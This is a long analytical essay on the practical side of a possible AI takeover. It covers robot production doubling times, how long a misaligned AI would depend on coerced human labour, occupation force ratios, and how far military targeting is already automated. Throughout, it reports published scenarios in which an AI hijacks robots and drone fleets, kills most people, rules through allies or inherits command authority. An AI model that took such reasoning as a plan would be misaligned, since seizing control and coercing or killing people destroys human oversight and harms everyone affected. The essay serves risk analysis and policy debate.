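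An AI could also do enormous damage without coming close to RAND's bar. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker, either a hostile state or a misaligned AGI, who takes over the robots people already use, such as cars, drones and delivery vehicles. In the paper's example, robots carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless vehicles block the highways. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of American container capacity. Such attacks could also slow the deployment of the armed forces. The robots would not need to repair or build anything, but the attacks would not give the attacker lasting control.

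Vermeer and his co-authors want manufacturers to favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones. Lee expects manufacturers to do that anyway, since a simple machine bolted to the floor with a person beside it is usually cheaper than a humanoid. If he is right, companies would continue to need human workers without having planned it.

### Keeping control while still needing people

To keep control, an AI would have to prevent people from taking power back, but it could still depend on their work. Every government in history has depended on the people it ruled. In 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war worked in Nazi Germany's economy, most of them under compulsion and many in arms factories. Some sabotaged what they made, but the regime fell because foreign armies defeated it.

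That regime also needed a great many human guards and overseers, who had to believe in it or at least fear it. An AI could replace many of them by supervising workers through the same cameras and earpieces it used to instruct them. If Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies is right, the AI could assign several to each worker, even if it needed tens of millions of workers. But surveillance alone can't make someone repair a cable if they refuse. The AI would need police, armed robots or control over food and medicine to carry out its threats, so it may need to automate some of its weapons well before it automates its mines.

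In Clymer's scenario, an AI is in roughly this position, with about 250 million survivors to draw on. That would be enough to meet Lee's estimate, unless the number of workers actually needed is in the hundreds of millions. Specialists would be harder to find than general labour, because if 3% of people survived at random, a team of 100 specialists would be reduced to about three. An AI that planned to rely on human labour would have good reason to kill fewer people, or to vaccinate engineers beforehand.

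For a takeover, the most important part of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is how long an AI would depend on human workers. If Cotra is right, an AI that had won a war might need them for only a year or two before robots could replace them. If Lee is right, it would have to keep millions of people obedient for a decade or longer, and a small group of them could wreck the few factories it relied on for chips.

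## Does automation before human-level AI change the outcome?

An AI that needed an automated army could take control of machines people had already built with present technology, or it could design and build its own after becoming very capable, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027. How much today's automation matters depends largely on how fast the AI could build. The usual measure is the doubling time, which is how long a stock such as robots or factory capacity takes to double. If robots could double every month, an AI that inherited no military robots would soon have more robots than any army has now. If doubling took years, the AI might have to fight with the machines people had already built.

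### From earpieces to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, sets out the argument for fast growth. An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to begin after AI has started to speed up its own research, because companies have less data on physical work than on office work. They also expect it to be slower at first, because a company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it has trained one but would need years to make millions of robots.

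The explosion starts with AI watching human workers through phones and telling them what to do, as with the workers with earpieces whom Cotra and Lee discussed. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains: about 2 from making ordinary workers as good as the best ones, about 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and about 2 from moving office workers into manual jobs. The product is 12, which they round to a tenfold increase in physical output, or a little over three doublings, without any new robots. The factor of 3 looks generous, since top firms probably also have better machines, which advice can't supply. But a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong thought the total might be far too low, because the best workers may be many times better than the average.

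Human workers can only become so efficient, so robots gradually replace them. Machines in many factories make parts for other machines, so the whole network produces more of itself even though no single robot copies itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double about once a year, whereas the latest doubling took six years. Growth then speeds up as robots get cheaper, because halving the cost of a robot lets factories make twice as many. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles.

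In the final stage, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest that robots could double. Another LessWrong reader asked why biology should set the limit, since nobody thinks cheetahs limit how fast robots can run. The objection is reasonable, but the comparison could just as easily be too generous, because rats don't need to build steel mills to reproduce. When Davidson and Hadshar extend the cost curves as far as sunlight would allow, their most aggressive version gives a doubling time of less than a second, which suggests that the curves stop being informative long before that.

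### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Forethought's preferred method is to calculate how long a factory takes to produce its own value. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital they used. If all that value had gone into new factories and machines, their capital would have doubled in about two years. This leaves out labour costs, which Davidson and Hadshar think would matter less than the gain from running factories day and night. They suppose that very capable AI managers would cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Without this guess, the estimate is still about two years.

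Davidson and Hadshar's other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and as well as the most productive people, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months. However, today's price assumes that the maker can spread the cost of a factory over ten years or so, while an industry that doubled every few months would have to build new factories all the time. That raises the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it somewhat because AI would do the thinking that engineers and managers are now paid for. They call the note rough, and its appendix ends with a doubling time "on the order of a few years", so the figure of one year is tentative.

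AI 2027 describes a faster version of the Second World War's conversion of car factories to make planes and tanks, this time run by superintelligent AI. Converted factories make robots that help build better factories, until the robot economy is as large as the human one and needs its own mines and power. Its rough guide to speed is that a modern car factory produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. A fully robotic economy might therefore reproduce itself in under a year if raw materials didn't run short, compared with about twenty years for the human economy to double.

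They think the robot economy could double in much less than a year, since plants and insects often double within weeks. They suggest it might eventually resemble a new kind of alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Kokotajlo made the same argument to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in September 2025, pointing out that grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water.

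Output by weight is a poor measure of how fast a factory could copy itself, though. A car factory buys its steel, glass and chips from other companies, and a tonne of cars is much easier to make than a tonne of the machine tools that make cars. Grass shows that physics allows fast copying, but that doesn't mean anyone could soon design a factory that copies itself like grass.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, deals with the problem of suppliers by including all of them. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the machines and buildings each industry holds. From these he calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and nearly all output went into new capacity. With 2017 American production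 methods, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If half of output went to human consumption, output would double every 20 months.

Binder explains that economies don't grow like this now because extra factories would have no workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

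His yearly doubling applies only once robots run everything, and growth is slower before then. In his model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Robot output grows much faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years.

These estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to the factory method, and AI 2027 refers to an earlier Forethought report that it basically agrees with. Binder's calculation is the most solid because it is based on a survey of what businesses bought, and it still implies that the first few years would be slow.

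### What could slow the growth

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI estimate how far ordinary engineers and factory workers could increase robot production. They suppose that robots become extremely useful at the end of 2027, when companies would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think that by the end of 2030 a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. Drones are easier, and 100 to 200 million a year seems achievable.

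The figures for humanoid robots, up to 10 million, imply that output would double every six to twelve months. That is at least as fast as the whole economy doubles in Binder's work, because robot makers can take over existing factories and parts. Once they had used up those factories and parts, they could grow only as fast as their suppliers.

Denain and Rivière found that wars have sped up production a great deal, but not instantly. In the Second World War, the growth rate of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, a doubling about every eight months. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry, even with massive government funding. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

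The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for strength, and each robot needs 20 to 40 of them. The world's entire output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière expect production to grow because reducers, unlike chips, don't need clean rooms. They leave out robots that build robots and assume that people manage everything, so their figures are closer to a lower bound than a forecast for a world with superintelligent AI.

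Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is more optimistic about converting car factories. His article *How quickly could robots scale up?* multiplies 90 million cars a year by 1,500 kilograms each. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and the factories are half as efficient at making robots, they could produce nearly a billion a year, perhaps within five years. Without converting car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 annual doublings. In the LessWrong discussion of the article, Kokotajlo guessed that a wartime effort could also reach a billion a year in five years, and that superintelligent AI could do it in about one. Todd replied that the five-year guess meant growing tenfold every year, which countries didn't quite manage even in the Second World War.

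Other commenters thought that comparing robots with cars by weight was misleading, because a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram. Todd had seen a claim that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. A commenter who travels to factories in Monterrey, Mexico, described planes full of technicians going to service the machines there. He calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need 22 times as much maintenance as an average American car.

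Todd answered that robot repair shops would become as common as garages. That would help with the cost, but wear also lengthens the doubling time. A stock of robots that would double every year if nothing broke would not grow at all if the robots lasted only 17 months on average, because every new robot would replace a broken one. If they lasted a week, as in Lee's example in Asterisk, the stock would shrink very quickly.

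Binder makes a good argument that production could keep growing even if a few jobs resist automation. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This assumes that the workers can learn the remaining job, which is more plausible for carrying boxes than for repairing chip-making machines. The argument is also weaker when applied to takeover, because the people doing the remaining task could refuse to work for a hostile AI, even if relying on them may hardly slow growth.

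In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped to write AI 2027, describes the sceptics' view that a shortage of computing power would slow AI research, while regulation and the time it takes to build factories would slow automation. On this view, the change would take decades, and armies would have many robots before any AI was clever enough to take control of them.

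### What is a head start worth?

If a stock grows at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a target is

time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting stock).

The logarithm counts the doublings needed to get from the starting stock to the target. Suppose an AI needs ten million humanoid robots, in line with Cotra's guess that an AI civilisation would need millions of bodies. If it starts with 16,000, Denain and Rivière's estimate of the number made in 2025, it needs 9.3 doublings. If people had already built 100 times as many, it would need only 2.6. Starting with 100 times as many robots reduces the number of doublings by log₂(100), or about 6.6, whatever the target.

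| Doubling time | Starting with 16,000 robots | Starting with 1.6 million | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 28 years | 8 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 9.3 years | 2.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 month | 9.3 months | 2.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 1 week | 9.3 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 6.6 weeks |

Denain and Rivière found an average doubling time of roughly three years across today's types of robot. At that speed, a hundredfold head start determines whether an AI gets its robots within a decade or within a generation. If the doubling time were one month, an AI that could hide for a year wouldn't need the head start.

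The table assumes that growth never speeds up. If the doubling time started at a year and halved after every three doublings, as Forethought's figures for the wider economy suggest, an AI with 16,000 robots would reach ten million in about 5.3 years. An AI with 1.6 million would need less than eight months if the industry had already learned to make robots cheaply by building them. If the AI's own designs were so different that this learning had to start over, it would need 2.6 years. So the experience gained by automating early may save the AI more time than the robots themselves.

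The formula also applies only to things that help to make more of themselves, such as factory robots, machine tools and reducer plants. FPV drones matter because someone can fight with them now, but they can't build anything, so having 100 times as many would not bring a robot economy any closer.

### When the AI can't wait

The strongest argument that today's fleets hardly matter rests on fast growth and rapid improvement in weapons. If an AI could deliver new weapons within months, as Agent-5 promises to do in AI 2027, drones from 2026 might be as useless against them as cavalry against tanks. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that an economy directed by superintelligent AI could reorganise itself about five times faster than the United States did in the Second World War. If he is right, an AI that could stay hidden or trusted for three years would gain little from capturing old weapons and would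 risk exposure by trying.

But an AI may not have three years. Suppose it has six months before a rival AI overtakes it or its developer replaces it. With a one-year doubling time, its stock of machines would grow by only 41%, and about 70% of them would still be ones people had built. With a one-month doubling time, the stock would grow 64-fold, and less than 2% of it would be machines people had built. Clymer's AI has about four months between taking over its developer's data centres and the war it provokes. It would gain little from a robot economy that doubled every year, which may be why it turns to disease and human recruits.

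Slow growth also gives people time to respond, and factories are hard to hide. A government that noticed an AI's factories in the first year could bomb them, perhaps with its own drones. Early automation can therefore help either side. A large drone fleet that obeys people would make it more dangerous for an AI to build factories openly, but if the AI had broken into the fleet's network, the drones would protect its factories.

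A head start also matters between countries. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a country that starts two years earlier has four times the production of its rival. By Lanchester's square law, four times as many units could match opponents that were each 16 times as effective. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race in *When will AI transform the physical world?* A misaligned AI might then prefer to work through the country that had more factories and would object less, even if another country had invented the AI.

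### Who is allowed to give the orders?

Early automation could also matter because it settles who may command. Factories can replace drones quickly, but permission to use them comes from laws, contracts and the habits of officers, which change more slowly. An army that automates before human-level AI arrives has to decide which software may choose targets, which networks connect its weapons, and whether a person must approve each attack. A more capable model could later inherit these arrangements through a routine upgrade, without anyone making a separate decision to give it control of an army.

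Decisions to automate early may be hard to reverse. If an army has disbanded its drone pilots and supply planners, switching off the AI after a warning would leave it unable to fight. Its commanders would have a strong motive to believe the warning was a false alarm, especially if a rival country's army was automated too. An army that had kept its pilots and planners could switch off the AI as a precaution and still fight.

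AI 2027 gives some idea of how much time earlier automation could save an AI. In its scenario, the president still has doubts about AI in command networks in August 2027, but the generals have accepted it by mid-2028. If fear of China can lead to approval that quickly, having approval in advance would save the AI less than a year. This would hardly matter to Agent-5, whose successor doesn't strike until 2030, but it could be decisive for an AI that had only six months.

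Automating early could also make a takeover harder if armies used the time to write rules while the software was still too weak to exploit gaps in them, and to install safeguards proposed against coups, such as remote off-switches, before they were needed. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on armies treating their own software as a possible threat, and the pressure to automate comes mostly from fear of other countries.

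## Can machines take and hold ground?

An AI with permission to command every drone in an army could destroy a town, but to run the town it would need people or machines on the ground. Many military writers expect this to be the last work that soldiers hand over to machines, partly because of the terrain. Ground robots, which are uncrewed land vehicles driven remotely or by their own software, have to cross the mud, craters and ruins that drones fly over. Lesia Bidochko (2026) notes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that robots that do well on test ranges often meet their hardest terrain for the first time in combat, and that a robot suited to a town may fail in dense woodland.

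Buildings are harder still, because a soldier searching a house has to climb stairs, open doors and cupboards, and decide whether anyone hiding behind them is dangerous. In Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, an officer in one of Ukraine's leading robot units says that ground robots struggle with physical obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can. Soldiers also have to search, escort, feed and guard anyone they detain. Governing the people who remain takes even more judgement, since occupiers have to find out who is hiding weapons, settle quarrels and keep the water running among people who may hate them.

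### Mostly delivery vehicles

Ukraine offers the best evidence of what ground robots can do in a war. Savchii and Schönborn (2026), in *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry*, estimate that Ukrainian companies built about 100 of them in 2023, 1,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025, at an average price of $20,000 to $30,000. By July 2026 the defence ministry had ordered over 22,000 more that year, mostly for transport and engineering, according to *Un misil de 2 millones de dólares para derribar un dron Shahed*, from the Spanish news site OKDiario. These may not all have been delivered, but many robots are evidently reaching the front. They completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and a record 31,398 in October, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

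Most of these missions are simple deliveries. Trucks bring supplies to depots in the rear, and soldiers used to move them forward in pickups, then on motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally on foot. Russian drones have made the last few kilometres so deadly that robots now do much of this work. Bidochko reports that robots make up to 90% of deliveries in one Ukrainian regiment. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, they moved 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes in January 2026, and the brigade says they now evacuate all its wounded and dead from the battlefield.

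Estimates of how much the robots fight vary. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, combat makes up 2% of the robots' tasks. Savchii and Schönborn put supply and evacuation at 90% of all use in 2025, which leaves at most 10% for everything else, including combat. The highest estimate for combat, 12%, comes from an officer of Ukraine's Land Forces Command, cited in March 2026 by the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics. He put engineering at 25% and supply and evacuation at only 47%. Some of the difference may come from definitions, because laying mines could count as either engineering or combat. The ministry's monthly totals don't help, since they seem to cover only supply and evacuation.

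The KSE Institute's researchers say armed robots are rare because they are hard to operate and maintain. A robot on an assault has to avoid mines and mud, and nobody is there to fix its gun if it jams. Driving and firing shake bolts loose and damage the electronics, so mechanics have to check the machine after every mission.

### Taking a position and keeping it

Ukraine has attacked several times with robots and no infantry. In December 2024, the Khartiia Brigade sent machine-gun robots, vehicles that lay and clear mines, and observation drones against Russian positions in the Kharkiv region, and infantry advanced afterwards. Nobody has independently verified the claim that this was the first documented ground assault by machines alone.

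The best-known case dates from the summer of 2025, although President Zelensky announced it only in April 2026. Infantry had twice failed to take a Russian position. A unit called NC13 then sent four ground robots loaded with explosives, together with FPV drones. One robot blew open the entrance to a shelter and another parked in front of it. The surviving Russians wrote their surrender on a piece of cardboard, and drones guided them to the Ukrainian lines. Twenty minutes later, Ukrainian soldiers moved in, without firing a shot, to hold the position the machines had taken.

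Later attacks went further. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators near Dobropillia used two armed ground robots and three aerial drones to kill five Russian soldiers who had hidden in a few small buildings behind Ukrainian lines. Clearing the buildings would also have required confirming that nobody was left inside.

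Most of these accounts come from the units themselves, which have good reason to publicise their successes. One attack failed in the autumn of 2026, when Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers and Russian drones defeated them. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) argues that this won't matter much, since Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. He is probably right about the cost, since 28 robots at average prices would cost less than a million dollars, much less than one modern tank. But the robots still have to reach a position before they can hold it.

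The strongest evidence that a robot can hold ground is a single machine that the Third Army Corps says held a frontline position for 45 days in late 2025. No soldiers were there with it, but it needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times. In the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026), David Kirichenko describes this mission but still thinks armies need soldiers to clear and hold terrain, for instance when small groups of Russians slip into a town. Policing an occupied town would also be harder than the robot's task, because a robot there would have to pick out a few enemies among many civilians, while almost anyone who approaches a frontline trench is an enemy.

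At least two Russians have also surrendered to NC13's ground robots. According to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claimed that more than 100 surrendered over the winter because of uncrewed systems, but his figure doesn't separate ground robots from aerial drones. These people wanted to surrender. If someone refuses to move, a robot with only a machine gun can't handcuff him, though it can shoot him.

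### Operators, mechanics and losses

People steer nearly all of these machines. The chief executive of a Ukrainian robot maker estimates that fewer than 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Each additional drone generally needs another operator, and a supply robot usually also has a reconnaissance drone watching over it, flown by a separate crew. Researchers at the KSE Institute write that the number of soldiers isn't falling, because people who used to walk to the front now drive robots from cover. The Third Army Corps still hopes to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026.

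Operating the robots is the part of this work an AI could take over most easily, because people already do it through a screen. The AI would still need mechanics and a working radio, fibre-optic or satellite link. A broken video link can strand a robot in a crater, and Russia has begun jamming the frequencies of Starlink, the satellite service many robots use.

Losses of ground robots are high. One brigade was losing two to five a day in late 2025, according to the head of Tencore, a company that makes them. At that rate, roughly 8 to 20 brigades would lose as many in a year as Ukraine built in 2025. When Ukraine sent seven robots to rescue a wounded soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, only the last one reached him. Ukrainian counts of Russian losses conflict. The defence ministry counts over 4,000 Russian ground robots hit in 2026 alone, but the General Staff counts 3,213 lost since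 2022 (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). An AI that had already defeated its opponents' armies would face far fewer drones and so would lose robots more slowly, but it would need them for years.

### Humanoids and robot dogs

Robots with legs might eventually climb the stairs that stop today's wheeled and tracked machines. So far, most of the evidence that they can fight comes from demonstrations. China's army showed a robot dog carrying a rifle during an exercise in Cambodia in May 2024, and later that year the US Army tried an armed robot dog as a defence against drones at Fort Drum, New York. These trials show that a walking robot can carry and fire a gun, but they did not test one under enemy fire.

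The American company Foundation has sent the first of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine for tests. *Pentru prima dată de la începutul războiului, Ucraina atacă Rusia cu roboți* (2026), a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, includes no test results, only the makers' hope that such robots will replace people in battle and use almost any firearm. Ukraine's armed forces have also launched a design competition to automate more of the front line. The announcement's picture of humanoid robots firing at human-shaped targets was made with an image generator.

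### How many machines would an occupation need?

Planners usually estimate the size of an occupying force from the number of inhabitants. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) explains that guards and patrols have to protect people where they live and cut guerrillas off from the population's help, so the size of the force depends far more on the population than on the number of guerrillas. Planners took from Quinlivan's work the figure of 20 security personnel, including police, for every 1,000 inhabitants.

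For the world's 8.2 billion people, that comes to

8.2 billion × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 164 million.

In AI 2027, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, they would need nearly 14 years to make 164 million. If they made 12 million in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would reach that total in the fourth year.

Wear makes the flat production rate even less adequate. If each robot lasted five years, factories making a million a month could never keep more than 60 million working, little more than a third of the number required. Wear would matter much less if output doubled every year, because most of the robots would be new.

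The figure of 20 per 1,000 has a weak empirical basis. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) traces it to 13 historical cases that Quinlivan examined. In his 1995 article, Quinlivan calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warns that the operations didn't always succeed. The ratio of 20 in that article describes two British campaigns, in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The table shows that other operations used very different ratios. Its figures for Algeria and Chechnya come from an article on the U.S. Army's website, and its last two columns apply the same two assumptions about robot production.

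| Security personnel per 1,000 people | Case | Equivalent for 8.2 billion people | Time at a million robots a month | If output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | American zone of Germany, from late 1945 | 18 million | 1.5 years | Second year |
| 6.6 | Dominican Republic, 1965 | 54 million | 4.5 years | Third year |
| 20 | Malaya, 1952; Northern Ireland | 164 million | 13.7 years | Fourth year |
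| About 60 | Algeria under the French, at the peak | 490 million | 41 years | Sixth year |
| Over 150 | Chechnya, 2003 | 1.2 billion | About 100 years | Seventh year |

The ratio of troops to inhabitants doesn't by itself determine whether an occupation works. In Germany, 2.2 troops per 1,000 inhabitants were enough to keep order among a defeated population with few guerrillas. The United Nations had the same ratio in Cambodia in the early 1990s, but Quinlivan writes that its force, which mainly supervised a ceasefire and an election, had no plausible ability to coerce or protect anyone. The American force in Germany was a kind of police. An AI might manage with as few if people had given up, but it could need many more if they thought it meant to kill them.

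A rival measure compares the number of occupiers with the number of insurgents. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 conflicts and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War and found that forces with more than ten soldiers per insurgent nearly always won. If one person in 500 takes up arms, the two rules give the same answer, because ten robots for each of 16.4 million insurgents is also 164 million. If only one in 10,000 fought, the AI would need about eight million robots. Quinlivan would distrust these estimates, as he quotes Richard Clutterbuck, a veteran of Malaya, who called such ratios of troops to guerrillas a "dangerous illusion".

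Robots also would not replace soldiers one for one. A robot that never slept could fill a post that takes about four people working 40-hour weeks. Quinlivan calculates that if a fifth of a force is abroad on six-month tours, each soldier gets two years at home between tours, so a government needs five soldiers for every one it keeps in the field. Robots need no rest, but they need repairs, and Ukraine's experience suggests they would need many. If machines could police people, 164 million might be too high, but if they could only guard roads and shoot, no number would be enough to govern a population that refused to cooperate.

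### Winning without an occupation

An AI may not need to occupy territory to take over. It could deter people from attacking it, rule through human allies, or kill people instead of governing them.

An AI would need the fewest robots if it relied on deterrence. Karnofsky's scenario of an AI headquarters and Shulman's scenario of biological threats both depend on making governments afraid to attack. But people outside the AI's territory would remain free to build a rival AI or prepare for another war. To get lasting control, the AI would have to stop them, which might mean guarding the world's chip factories and large data centres. That would be a much smaller job than policing 8.2 billion people, but it would still require robots or human guards.

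Threats can also make a government run its country for an attacker. Japan surrendered in August 1945 before the Allies had landed on its four main islands, and the occupiers then ruled largely through Japanese officials. An AI might keep a frightened government in office in the same way. However, Japan had already lost its navy and most of its cities, and attacks from a distance don't always make a government give in. In 2026 Ukraine struck power stations, roads and tankers that supply Russian-occupied Crimea, which made the peninsula harder to hold. Bidochko (2026), in *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, still thinks that Ukraine cannot liberate it quickly.

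The case for human allies rests largely on the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the 16th century. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, made that case in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts. The paper replies to the view that taking over the world requires having more power than everyone else combined, or growing much faster than everyone else for a while. In its three cases, small groups with modest advantages in technology and experience conquered far larger societies. Kokotajlo cautioned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read more history and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

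The ratios of invaders to inhabitants in these conquests were tiny. Cortés had about a thousand Spaniards when he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, alongside tens of thousands of local allies. Estimates of central Mexico's population before the conquest start at around five million, so there was at most one Spaniard for every 5,000 people, a hundredth of the planners' ratio. The same ratio for the whole world would give 1.6 million robots, less than two months' production in AI 2027. Local allies were also important in Quinlivan's case of Malaya, where police and special constables, most of them local, made up nearly two thirds of the full-time force.

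Critics of the essay objected that the conquests in the Americas owed much to disease. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in the success of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Another reader answered, correctly, that Afonso mostly took trading ports and didn't conquer civilisations. But that may make him the most useful precedent of the three, because a small force that controls a few places everyone depends on can dictate terms without governing the land behind them. For an AI, those places might be chip factories and power stations. However, Portugal's ports never gave it control over India's interior.

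An AI that relied on allies would have to keep them loyal. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men, just after a civil war, and soon installed a young noble called Manco as a puppet ruler. In 1536 Manco turned on the Spanish and besieged Cuzco for months. He failed to retake the city, but an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. An AI whose allies rebelled like this might lose its power supply as well as territory. It would have to give its allies something they wanted, such as money, safety or a share of power, and couldn't easily pursue plans that would kill them.

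If the AI killed most people, it would have far fewer to govern. If 3% of humanity survived, as in Clymer's story, 20 robots per 1,000 people would be about five million robots, which would take five months to build at the production rate in AI 2027. But the AI would lose most of the workers it might still need. It would also have to find the survivors, some of them in forests, mountains and cellars, where ground robots work worst. Flying drones do this in AI 2027, while Clymer's story uses human soldiers, whom the AI has to keep fed and obedient for years.

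## How much of command and supply do machines run?

When a ground robot holds a trench, people steer it, bring its ammunition and fix its gun. To do without them, an AI would have to automate command and supply, which counts of drones and robots leave out. Machines have recently taken on much more of the work in command than in supply.

### From sensor to strike

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026.

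Maven puts data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The American command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software labels possible targets in the pictures, and an analyst checks the labels. An officer selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer picks one, orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result on drone video. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can turn damage reports into a new target list within minutes.

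Since late 2024, Maven has also used Anthropic's language model Claude. Officers can, for instance, ask for a list of radar stations or senior commanders ranked by importance. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. That would be a combined 50-fold gain, but outsiders can't check it. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

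Software now does most of the searching, sorting and matching. People still confirm what it finds, choose the target and the weapon, and give the order. Other people then load the bombs and fly the aircraft.

### How long does an approval take?

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that isn't the time an officer spent on each, because several officers can work at once and planners presumably chose many of the first day's targets before the war. The pace later fell. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

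CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That probably overstates the software's effect, since the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that American and Israeli forces together hit about twice as many targets in the first days in Iran as Israel hit in the opening days of its bombing of Gaza. Israel was using AI in Gaza too, so neither comparison isolates the effect of Maven.

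A few reports directly describe how long people take to approve targets. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that an operator in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. The same year, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person that a program called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account.

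In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the corps needed about 20 people to match the targeting cell of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller cut in staff would leave far fewer people who could notice a mistake or refuse an order.

Critics worry that approval becomes a formality at such speeds. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review, cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that people overloaded with data will just keep clicking "accept". The review found no paper that specified what a government should measure to tell real control from routine clicking, such as the time officers have for each decision. An army could therefore report that a person had approved every strike when hardly anyone had examined the targets.

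### What the rules require

American policy regulates autonomous weapons more closely than the software that suggests targets. Under Directive 3000.09, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need" but must notify Congress. The Pentagon must test the weapon against enemies who adapt, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request an operator's input.

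The required "human judgment" can be quite distant from the attack. It covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. These details come from the 2023 version, and some may have changed, because the White House ordered an update in June 2026 that was due in early September. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision, including shorter testing and less room for commanders' judgment.

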